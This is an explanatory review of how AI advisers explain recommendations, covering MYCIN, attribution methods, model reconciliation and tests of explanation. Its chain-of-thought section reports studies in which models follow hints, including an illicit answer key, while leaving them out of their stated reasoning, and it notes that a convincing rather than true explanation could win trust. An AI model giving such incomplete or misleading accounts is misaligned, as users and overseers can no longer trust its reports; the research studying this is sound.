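# Explanations from AI advisers: what they are, how they are tested, and whether they improve human decisions

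## What advisory agents are and why they are asked to explain

An advisory agent, or adviser, is an AI system that recommends, predicts or argues while a person, called the user, makes the final decision. Software that estimates whether a lump is cancerous is an adviser if a doctor decides what to do. A chatbot is also an adviser when a doctor asks it which drug the guidelines favour before writing a prescription. An explanation is anything the adviser adds to its recommendation to help the user understand or judge that recommendation, such as a highlighted region of an image, a comparable past case or a paragraph of reasons. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops such explanations.

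### The arrangement

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives the example of a physician deciding whether a patient should have a biopsy, an invasive procedure that takes a tissue sample for testing. The physician does not know whether the disease is present but has information about the patient, such as a chest radiograph. A computer-vision model processes the radiograph and outputs a risk score, which may come with an explanation. The physician then decides whether to order the biopsy. Without a biopsy, the patient's true state stays hidden, so a physician who wrongly holds back may get no immediate sign of the mistake. The example also allows for information that the physician can observe directly but the model never receives.

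An AI adviser recommends a decision on a case and may explain its recommendation, and then a person decides. Studies arrange these steps differently. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, a 2026 study of software that looks for collapsed lungs, six intensive-care physicians recorded their own judgement of each radiograph, then reviewed it with the software's heatmaps and recorded a final diagnosis. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, also from 2026, clinicians saw the disease categories that the model predicted, with no confidence score or heatmap. They received advice without an explanation, which is the baseline needed to measure what an explanation adds.

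AI systems that advise on biopsies are already in clinical testing. *Reducing Benign Breast Biopsies in Women Aged 35 Years or Younger* evaluated ultrasound software that marks a lesion with labels such as "Probably Malignant". A lesion could skip biopsy only if it met three criteria, based on the clinician's own grading, the software's output and the patient's age. Of 151 lesions in the younger women, 87 qualified, and all 87 were benign. However, the group contained only five cancers, and the researchers applied the criteria retrospectively at a single centre. *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI in prostate cancer* found that AI support led less-experienced radiologists to recommend fewer biopsies. Their specificity, the share of patients without significant cancer whom they correctly cleared, rose by about 13 percentage points. Across the readers, however,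 sensitivity fell, so they caught a smaller share of the significant cancers.

In full automation, the system's output is the decision. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, treats collaboration between people and AI as the opposite of full automation, and notes that people remain responsible for outcomes even where AI does much of the work. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the same distinction, with the AI sharing its output and the person staying accountable for the final decision.

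Many people besides an adviser's user want explanations from AI systems, for different reasons. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, list developers who want to debug a model, managers who are considering whether to adopt it, regulators who audit it, and people whose lives it affects, who may want to contest a result. For this last group, the European Union's data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The user of an adviser has one case to decide, often in little time, so an explanation that suits an auditor may not suit the user. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that the formality regulators and auditors need can conflict with the simplicity end users look for. A single user's needs also change. In an example from Liao and Varshney, a doctor who is new to a risk-assessment tool wants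 an overview of how it behaves, and later wants to know why it gave a particular patient a certain rating.

### Why explanation was supposed to help

Organisations keep a person involved partly for accountability and partly in the hope that combining human and AI abilities will work better than relying on one alone. This combination is called collaborative intelligence. IEEE's *Collaborative Intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, describes a division of labour in which people supply contextual judgement and ethical reasoning while AI supplies fast pattern recognition and consistent execution. In business writing, Wilson and Daugherty's *Collaborative Intelligence* argued optimistically that AI would do more to complement human abilities than to replace them. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) was more ambitious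 and looked for goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone.

Akata and colleagues listed common sense and general world knowledge among machines' weaknesses, but that part of their list is now out of date. Differences in information are probably a stronger reason to expect people and machines to complement each other. For example, a physician has examined and talked to the patient, while the model has processed far more radiographs than a physician could look at in a career.

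It also matters how the person's judgement and the machine's are combined. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, separates complementary settings from hybrid ones. In a complementary setting, the person and the machine each form their own judgement, and the outcome comes from coordinating the two. The paper's example is breast screening in which AI flags likely abnormalities on mammograms. In a hybrid setting, the person and the machine make up one integrated cognitive system. Two people with the same role in a procedure can still differ in this respect. A physician who studies the radiograph before looking at the risk score is closer to the complementary case, while one who sees the score first may come to judge the image through it and so be less useful as an independent check.

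With only a score, the physician can follow it, ignore it or give it some vague weight. An explanation might show that the model had reacted to a surgical clip and not to the lung tissue, so the physician could easily discount the score. Or it might point to a faint shadow that the physician had missed and prompt a second look. The main argument for explanations is that they should help users tell good advice from bad in each case. According to IEEE, a team of people and AI needs a person who can understand, verify and, where appropriate, override the AI's contribution, and errors go uncaught when its reasoning is opaque. The argument is plausible, but Haag pooled the experiments and found that explanations add only a small average gain over advice alone.

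### The kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores or highlights the inputs that most influenced the output. On the chest radiograph, it might appear as a heatmap over the edge of a nodule. For tabular data, it might be a ranked list with age and smoking history at the top. As Liao and Varshney describe it, the widely used technique LIME first adds small amounts of noise to the case to create a set of near neighbours. It then fits a simple linear model that mimics the original model's behaviour on those neighbours, and reports the linear model's weights as the importance of each feature. Another technique, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory to score each feature by its average contribution across all the combinations of features it could join.

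Explanations that use similar examples show the physician an earlier patient's radiograph, chosen because it most resembles the current one and the model made the same prediction for both. A user who knows nothing about machine learning can still look at the two images and ask whether they are alike.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have rated a patient as low risk if the nodule had been smaller and smooth-edged. Algorithms that generate these explanations usually search for the smallest change that would alter the output. An example can serve the same purpose. Guo and colleagues use the nearest neighbour for which the model predicted the other label, so the physician sees a similar patient whom the model classified differently.

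A rationale gives reasons in ordinary language, much as a colleague would. For example, it might read, "The nodule has grown since last year's scan and its border is irregular, so a biopsy is advisable." It can include reasons that can't be marked on an image, such as the growth between two scans.

Stated confidence is the simplest of the five. The adviser reports its confidence in its advice as a percentage or in graded words. The breast-ultrasound software's "Probably Malignant" label is a coarse example. Some researchers would not call this an explanation because it gives no reason for the advice. Liao and Varshney define explanation more broadly to include information about a model's uncertainty, performance and training data, because users ask about those things too.

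Some models need no separate explanation, such as a short decision tree whose branches users can read for themselves. Most of the techniques above are for models that are too complex to read, so a second procedure approximates them. That approximation can be wrong. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what actually produced the output.

### From MYCIN to language models

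AI advisers have explained their advice since the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford built MYCIN to advise physicians on severe infections, such as those of the bloodstream. MYCIN applied rules that its builders had collected from experts. One rule was that if an organism is gram-negative and spherical, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The .8 was a certainty factor, an early form of stated confidence.

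MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed, in program code, the rule MYCIN was applying when it asked the physician a question. The team noticed that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

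*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session with MYCIN. When the program asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, the physician types WHY. MYCIN prints that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, lists what it has already established about the organism, and gives the rule it is trying to apply, which is that an infection that did not start in hospital is strong evidence for one family of bacteria. Typing WHY again brings up the reason the program needs the category. The physician can also type HOW to see the basis for an earlier conclusion. For one property of the organism, MYCIN gives the rule and the certainty factors it used. For another, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question that the physician had answered. MYCIN could produce these explanations because it kept a record of every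 goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried.

Around 1980, Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* surveyed 146 physicians about what a computer consultant should be able to do. They rated the ability to explain its advice highest, at an average of 1.42 on a scale from −2 to +2. Never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45. More than half of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, so they did not represent the profession as a whole, and wanting explanations is not evidence that explanations improve decisions. But MYCIN's builders had another reason to take the wish seriously: physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on the advice, so they have to understand it.

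The printed rules stated that a conclusion followed from certain findings but not why, because the program did not include the underlying medical mechanism. This gap was most obvious when the team tried to teach with the rules.

Unlike MYCIN, a neural network has no list of rules to translate into English, and by the 2010s such models were outperforming the readable ones on many tasks. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, launched its explainable AI programme in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) focused on the end user, typically an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a data-analysis system and has to decide which ones to pursue. They expected this user to ask more than MYCIN's two questions, including why the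 system did not choose something else, when it fails and when it can be trusted. They also thought that older systems had fallen short because summarising a program's inner workings is not enough to explain it, and they wanted experiments with people to establish whether an explanation worked.

Today's best-known advisers are language models, which explain their recommendations in fluent prose in the same reply. Many also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and some products show it to the user in full or in summary. Users can ask why in their own words and get a reply, much as they could with MYCIN. But while MYCIN looked up the rules it had applied, a language model composes new text, which is not guaranteed to describe what produced the earlier answer.

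Large numbers of people consult these systems. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues concluded in *How People Use ChatGPT* that the chatbot's economic value comes through decision support. The United Nations University (UNU) reports in *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* that 49% of ChatGPT messages seek advice or information. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, more than 80% of doctors reported using AI professionally, and nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care.

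A study published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026 examined 271 million questions that more than 950,000 American clinicians had asked OpenEvidence, a medical service. A French-language summary, *OpenEvidence* (2026), reports that 33.1% of the questions concerned treatment and 13.9% diagnosis. Three of the study's authors work for the company, and the study measured how clinicians used the service, not whether its answers were right. The accompanying editorial warned that a citation in an answer does not guarantee that the model interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions fell outside the clinician's own field, where an answer is hardest to check.

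## What an explanation from an adviser can be about

A physician who asks an AI adviser why it recommends a biopsy may want to know how the system arrived at its output, what about the patient makes a biopsy advisable, why a biopsy is better than another option, or what the physician has missed. Researchers use the word "explanation" for answers to all four questions. An answer can succeed in one sense and fail in another, so people who disagree about whether AI explanations are good are sometimes talking about different things.

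### Four meanings, one biopsy

A process account describes how the system produced its output. For the biopsy, one such account might be that the image model responded most strongly to the pixels along the nodule's upper edge, and that without them the risk score would have been 0.2 instead of 0.7. Heatmaps and other feature attributions are process accounts. Whether the account is true depends only on what happened inside the system, not on whether the patient is healthy.

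Reasons about the case are facts that count for or against the biopsy itself, such as the nodule's growth since last year, its irregular border, and the patient's thirty years of smoking. A second physician could check these facts and find them convincing without knowing that an AI was involved. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, uses "justification" for an account of why a decision is good that need not describe how anyone reached it.

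A contrastive explanation answers the user's own question, "Why this and not that?" Suppose the physician was planning to repeat the scan in three months. The smoking history is little help, because it is a reason to follow up the nodule either way. The nodule's growth does answer the question, because the physician would be waiting to see whether it grows, and it already has.

A correction gives the user a missing fact about the situation or fixes a mistaken belief about it. If the physician assumes that the nodule is stable because she has not seen last year's scan from another hospital, the whole explanation could be "An earlier scan exists, and the nodule was smaller," since she already knows what growth implies. A colleague who had seen both scans would learn nothing from the same sentence.

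"The nodule has grown" is therefore a reason about the case, an answer to the question about waiting, and a correction. It can also be a process account only if the model received the earlier scan. If the model processed only today's radiograph, growth played no part in the score, though it may still be a good reason for a biopsy.

Explanations about the world and explanations about the tool are easy to confuse because, as Miller (2023) points out in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, a person taking advice has to judge both at once. A physician using a diagnostic AI considers which disease would explain the patient's symptoms, and also what might have led the AI to its diagnosis. According to Miller, explainable AI has mostly helped with the judgement about the tool. An early example is MYCIN, which printed the rules it had applied.

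### How people explain things to each other

Miller's 2017 survey drew on more than 250 publications. Its main conclusions were that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social. Miller also complained that AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although other fields had studied the question for decades.

Explanations are contrastive because people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of something else. Miller adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms, "fact" for what happened and "foil" for the alternative. For example, "Because she was hot" answers "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

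Contrastive questions are often easier to answer than open ones. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why it labelled a picture a beetle and not a spider, the program only has to point out that the animal has six legs. Bees and flies also have six legs, so a full explanation of the label "beetle" would have to mention wings, eyes and the absence of a sting as well. However, people often leave the foil unspoken. If the adviser takes the question to be "Why a biopsy, as opposed to no biopsy?", it has to list every cause. To avoid this, it has to ask what alternative the physician has in mind, or guess.

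People rarely want or give the complete cause of an event, so explanations are selected. People pick one or two causes out of a very large number, and the choice reflects their biases as well as the facts. Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than statistics. On this view, "Most nodules like this one are malignant" is a weak explanation unless it comes with a cause for the pattern. But a physician deciding on a biopsy needs to know how likely cancer is, so information can help a person decide even when it doesn't satisfy them as an explanation.

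Explanations are social in that one person passes knowledge to another and adapts it to what the other already seems to believe. Miller therefore argues that extracting a chain of causes from a model and displaying it does not explain anything. Someone looking at the display might be able to work out an explanation from it, but most lay users could not.

Not all philosophers accept that explanation is always contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber allow for plain questions with no foil, which people ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites David-Hillel Ruben's view that older theories of explanation can handle contrasts well, which would make contrastive theories interesting but unnecessary. This dispute matters little for advisers, because a user with a decision to make nearly always has an alternative, even if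 it is only to do nothing. The same paper still recommends contrastive explanations on practical grounds, because they are simpler to generate than an account of the whole model.

### Explanation as a correction to the user's model

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with choosing sequences of actions, have formally defined the idea of a correction. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) objected that earlier planners justified their plans entirely in terms of their own model of the task, which it called a soliloquy. Such an explanation works for an expert who knows the system's model, but most users have a different model, which makes the plan look wrong to them.

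In their setting, a model M contains the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and the available actions, each with its preconditions, effects and cost. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan does not reach the goal. Write C\*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan that does. The adviser recommends a plan π\* that is optimal in its own model, M_A:

C(π\*, M_A) = C\*(M_A).

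The user judges that plan by a different model, M_U. The user needs an explanation when C(π\*, M_U) > C\*(M_U), which means the user can see what looks like a better way to reach the goal.

Chakraborti and colleagues then write each model as a set of elementary statements, Γ(M), such as "moving requires a tucked arm". An explanation turns the user's model into a new one, M′, through changes that bring it closer to the adviser's. The explanation is complete if the recommended plan is optimal in the new model:

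C(π\*, M′) = C\*(M′).

The minimally complete explanation is the complete explanation that changes the fewest statements. In symbols, it minimises |Γ(M′) Δ Γ(M_U)|, where Δ gives the statements that appear in only one of the two sets.

Their example is a warehouse robot called Fetch that has to move a block. It plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. The user sees no point in tucking the arm, but the robot may topple if it moves with its arm out and its torso raised. The user's model differs from the robot's in three respects: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The minimally complete explanation contains only the requirement for a tucked arm, because that is enough to make the four-step plan optimal.

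The biopsy example fits the same form, with invented costs that combine risk, discomfort and expense. The goal is to find out whether the nodule is cancerous. A repeat scan costs 2, but in both models it can settle the question only if the nodule has been stable so far. A biopsy costs 5. The physician wrongly assumes that the nodule is stable and that the patient still takes a blood thinner, which would raise the cost of a biopsy to 7.

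| Model | Repeat scan | Biopsy | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's original model | 2 | 7 | Repeat scan |
| After correcting only the blood thinner | 2 | 5 | Repeat scan |
| After correcting only the growth | Cannot reach the goal | 7 | Biopsy |
| Adviser's model | Cannot reach the goal | 5 | Biopsy |

Telling the physician about the blood thinner narrows the gap between the biopsy and the best plan from 5 to 3. It counts as an explanation under the general definition, which asks only that the gap should shrink, but it is not complete. Telling the physician about the growth closes the gap. That is the minimally complete explanation, and the physician can go on being wrong about the blood thinner without choosing the wrong plan. (In practice the mistake could matter for how the biopsy is done, but the definition covers only the choice of plan.)

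A minimal explanation can stop working when the user learns more. If Fetch's user later hears that moving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan looks broken again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction to the user's model can invalidate it. To be monotonic, Fetch's explanation must also state that tucking the arm lowers the torso. An explanation that lists every difference between the two models is always monotonic and is easy to compute, but it may overwhelm the user with irrelevant detail.

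The definition closely fits Miller's account. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that model reconciliation is contrastive, because it implicitly compares the plan being explained with every other plan in the user's model. It is also social, because it depends on what the user believes, and selective, because it leaves out what makes no difference.

For this approach, Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the system already has the user's model, in the same format as its own, and that the user can find the best plan as reliably as the planner can. Neither assumption is safe with a busy physician. Several explanations can also tie for the smallest. The theory treats these as equivalent, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some more than others. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*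 (2021) instead turns the user's question into a constraint on the planning problem. If the physician asks "Why not repeat the scan?", the planner works out the best plan that includes a repeat scan, and the physician can compare the two plans. The system needs the physician's question, but not a full model of what the physician believes.

The definition does not require the adviser's model to be true. If the nodule appears to have grown only because the two hospitals used different scanners, the smallest complete explanation passes the adviser's mistake on to the physician in one convincing sentence. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the user might instead dispute the change and try to correct the system. A physician who has better information than the adviser needs to be able to do this.

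### What faithfulness requires

Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output, is the standard for process accounts. It does not require a record of every calculation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, accept a simplified account as long as it identifies the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they led to the output. They break this down into four conditions:

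- Causal relevance: each stated step matters, so replacing it with its opposite should affect the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else.
- Completeness: the account includes every critical cause.
- Soundness: the reasoning follows proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

They hold to soundness less strictly than to the other items on the list. Soundness is an odd item to include, because if a system reasons badly, a faithful account of its reasoning will also be unsound.

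An explanation can be faithful without being convincing or useful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether people find an explanation coherent and understandable) and utility (whether it helps them achieve their goals).

An explanation that misdescribes how a model reached its answer can still help a user check that answer. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table, with a component for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and this ran alongside features that calculated the sum. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the units, carry the one and add the tens. That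 description is unfaithful because it leaves out the lookup. But a user can follow the school method to check whether 95 is right, and the accurate account, about numbers near 36 and near 60, would not help them do that.

An explanation in medicine can give sound reasons that the system never used. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation does not describe how the model reached the diagnosis, but the reasons it gives about the case may be excellent, and the doctor can use them to check the diagnosis. If a patient resembles the training cases in misleading ways, however, the model copies the wrong diagnosis. The textbook explanation sounds just as good, and the doctor has no hint that the diagnosis was based on resemblance to other cases.

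The opposite case is an accurate account that no user can apply. An extreme example is a full list of the multiplications inside a neural network, which would be complete but useless to a physician. Researchers have built tools that turn a model's internal activity into something more readable. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three of these tools help predict what a model will do. An AI agent read a transcript of the model's behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated whether the edit would change that behaviour. The researchers scored the estimates against the effects they had already measured by running each edit. For both models studied, the agent did no better with the tools than with the transcript alone.

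The tools' output usually included both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected them. For one tool, the output explicitly identified the feature as a cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. The predictor was an AI agent, not a person, and some of the output was misleading, so the result doesn't only reflect a failure to use accurate information. Still, it suggests that information about the inside of a model does not automatically give someone an explanation they can use.

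### When attribution methods disagree

Two feature-attribution methods can explain the same prediction differently. For the same model, radiograph and risk score, one heatmap might highlight the edge of the nodule and another a patch of tissue beside it. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which named the problem, used interviews with data scientists to develop measures of disagreement and found that leading methods often disagreed. The data scientists had no principled way to decide which explanation to believe.

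These methods rank features very differently, though practitioners widely treat them as interchangeable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that, across six methods and four benchmarks, the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods put the features in the same order of importance, and 0 would mean that their orders were unrelated.

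*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many of these methods disagree because they compute different quantities, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one of them is wrong. They often differ in their baseline, the reference input against which they measure each feature's contribution. Suppose a risk model adds 0.02 for each year of age and 0.05 for each millimetre of nodule, and a patient is 60 with a 12 mm nodule. Measured from zero, age contributes 1.2 and the nodule 0.6, so age looks twice as important. Measured from an average patient aged 58 with a 6 mm nodule, age contributes 0.04 and the nodule 0.30, so the nodule looks more important. Both results are correct, because the first divides up the patient's whole score and the second divides up the difference between that score and the average patient's.

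The baseline is a foil in Miller's sense, the alternative that the actual case is compared with. A physician who reads "age: most important" without knowing the baseline doesn't know which comparison the ranking describes. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also traces misreadings to the choice of baseline and to how the results are displayed.

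Stating the baseline would resolve only some of the disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of intuitively desirable properties all at once, so any choice of method gives up at least one of them. The paper calls a method unstable only when it ranks the features differently from one run to the next with the same settings. Users of an adviser rarely learn any of this. They see one heatmap, made with a method and baseline that the developer chose.

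### Whether a chain of thought reveals what drove the answer

Many language models write out a chain of thought in plain language before they answer. This seems to offer a way around these difficulties, because reading the chain of thought should be enough if it is the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues looked at 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that about 22% relied on this assumption for their methods or safety arguments, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

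To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

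*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve models with publicly available weights. The 498 questions covered 57 academic subjects and graduate-level science. All the hints pointed to a wrong answer. One attributed it to a Stanford professor, another told the model that it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation, and others presented it as part of the question's metadata, as what the automatic grader expected, or as obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key. Young also tested a sixth condition, reordering the options, but left it out of the main analysis. In 10,276 of 41,832 runs, the hints changed the model's answer to the suggested one. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was almost unrelated to their size.

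Models acknowledged the illicit answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. This is a problem for advisers because the last two hints most resemble what users type. For example, a physician might mention that the surgeon thinks a nodule is benign. If the model goes along with the surgeon but cites only the nodule's smooth borders, the physician may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

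Young also searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in roughly 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though part of it may be brevity, since a short answer leaves out most of the preceding reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer is less likely to learn of the hint. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often see only a summary by a smaller model or a status label such as "analysing", rather than the full chain of thought.

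These percentages are not fixed properties of the models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the 2025 experiment and 74.8% in Young's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The rate also depends on how one judges whether a chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Young's main results used a language model as the judge and gave an overall rate of 69.7%, while a second procedure, which combined keywords with a panel of three other models, gave 82.6%. For the professor hint, the two procedures gave 53.9% and 97.3%. They were partly measuring different things, since a chain of thought can mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion determined the answer.

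Researchers also disagree about what an unmentioned hint proves. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that it may show only that the explanation is incomplete, since a neural network does many things at once and any readable account has to leave most of them out. They ran the hint test on three small models and classed at least 80% of the affected chains of thought as unfaithful, much as others had. Then they tested the same chains in other ways. In one test, they replaced the chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had been contributing to it. In another, they altered the model so that it "unlearned" individual steps. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful chains passed one of these tests.

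They also sampled repeatedly to see whether a model that left out the hint once would mention it on another try. With the professor hint and 16 tries, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra tries made little difference for hints in metadata or visual markings. So leaving out the professor hint looks more like selective reporting, at least in one model, while the metadata omissions look more like real unfaithfulness.

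Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission is different from a falsehood. But Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness, so some of the dispute is about what "faithfulness" means. A user also normally reads one answer, not sixteen. If the surgeon's opinion tipped the recommendation and the physician's answer doesn't mention it, it doesn't help the physician that another run might have.

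*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to get the answer right. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into chains of thought, measures whether they carry through to what follows, and links the chain's causal role to the difficulty of the task. If that pattern holds for advisers, the chain of thought behind a complicated dosage calculation is a more credible account of how the adviser reached its answer than the one behind a routine recommendation that the model could have produced immediately.

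### Does the user need the true history?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes faithfulness as "largely irrelevant" to a person deciding a single case. Fok and Weld argue that such a user needs a way to check whether the recommendation is correct, and that a description of the system's reasoning seldom provides one. They accept that faithful accounts may be useful for other purposes, such as debugging a model or predicting whether it will cope with new kinds of data. On their view, the textbook explanation for a copied diagnosis succeeds if the doctor can use it to confirm the diagnosis.

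Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence, hide the ways a model fails, and mislead people about why it made a decision. Lack and colleagues go further and would discourage people from asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. Barez and colleagues see value in chains of thought for communication and for monitoring models, but want independent tests of faithfulness before anyone offers a chain of thought as an explanation.

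The value of an explanation depends largely on whether the user can check its claims. "The nodule has grown by 3 mm" is a claim about the patient, which the physician can check by measuring the nodule on both scans. The measurement is no less accurate if the model never used it. "I gave the growth more weight than the patient's age" is a claim about the system, which the physician can't check and which is useless if false. Many rationales mix the two kinds of claim in one paragraph, and users who trust the facts about the patient may extend that trust to the claims about the system.

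A rationale made up entirely of checkable facts can still mislead by omission. An adviser could list three true reasons for a biopsy and leave out two good reasons against it, and a physician who confirmed every item could still misjudge the balance. Miller observed in a 2017 survey that if an explanation is meant to win the user's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might serve that purpose better than the true one. The adviser's goal for the explanation then differs from the user's.

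The case for ignoring faithfulness is also weaker when a physician uses the same adviser repeatedly. Over a few hundred patients, faithful explanations could show the physician that the model tends to react to surgical clips or agree with what the referring surgeon wrote, and the physician could discount its advice accordingly. A textbook rationale for every case would hide these tendencies.

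## How explanations are tested: understanding, trust and reliance

Researchers who develop explanations for AI systems rarely test them on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of a large database that found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a term such as "human experiment" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a test with people. The true share is probably higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", a common name for such a test. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which only one in five included tests with users.

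The quality of the tests varied too. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and in many, participants answered little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they found the system explainable. A yes does not show whether the person can predict what the system will do, trusts it, or makes better decisions with it. An explanation can achieve any one of these without the others.

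### Three levels of testing

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests into three levels by whether people take part and how close the task is to the real one.

Functionally grounded tests involve no people. The researcher computes a formal property that stands in for quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions. The hint tests that Young and others ran on chains of thought also belong in this category, because no user had to read or use the chain. These tests require few resources, are easy to repeat, and are a sensible way to study faithfulness. But they can't show that people understand a shorter explanation better, or that a faithful one improves their decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly for kinds of explanation that have already worked with people, for methods that are still immature, and for cases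 where an experiment on people would be unethical.

In human-grounded tests, people perform a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output (forward simulation), or work out how the input would have to change to produce a different output (counterfactual simulation). For an AI that advises on biopsies, a volunteer without medical training could read a list of weighted features and predict whether the model will rate the patient as high risk. The volunteer doesn't need to know whether the patient has cancer, so the test separates understanding of the model from medical skill. For the same reason, it can't show whether a physician would order the right biopsies.

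In application-grounded tests, the intended users do the real task or part of it, such as physicians making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help with the same task. These tests give the most direct evidence, but they are slow and expensive, and the results apply to one tool, one task and one group of users. Such tests are also uncommon. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. The participants were lay people or online workers in 20 of the studies, and seven studies used a simulated AI.

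Tests based on formal properties or simplified tasks can replace tests on real tasks only if their results agree. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not settle which formal properties and simplified tasks predict performance on real tasks. They proposed building a large table, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in each cell, and searching it for patterns. Filling in such a table would take a long time, but two sets of experiments have compared different measures on the same material.

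### Predicting a model and deciding well

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 online participants across four experiments to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. In the first experiment, everyone who had the model saw the same apartments and predicted prices, and only the presentation differed. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either the weight on each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom, or a black box. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

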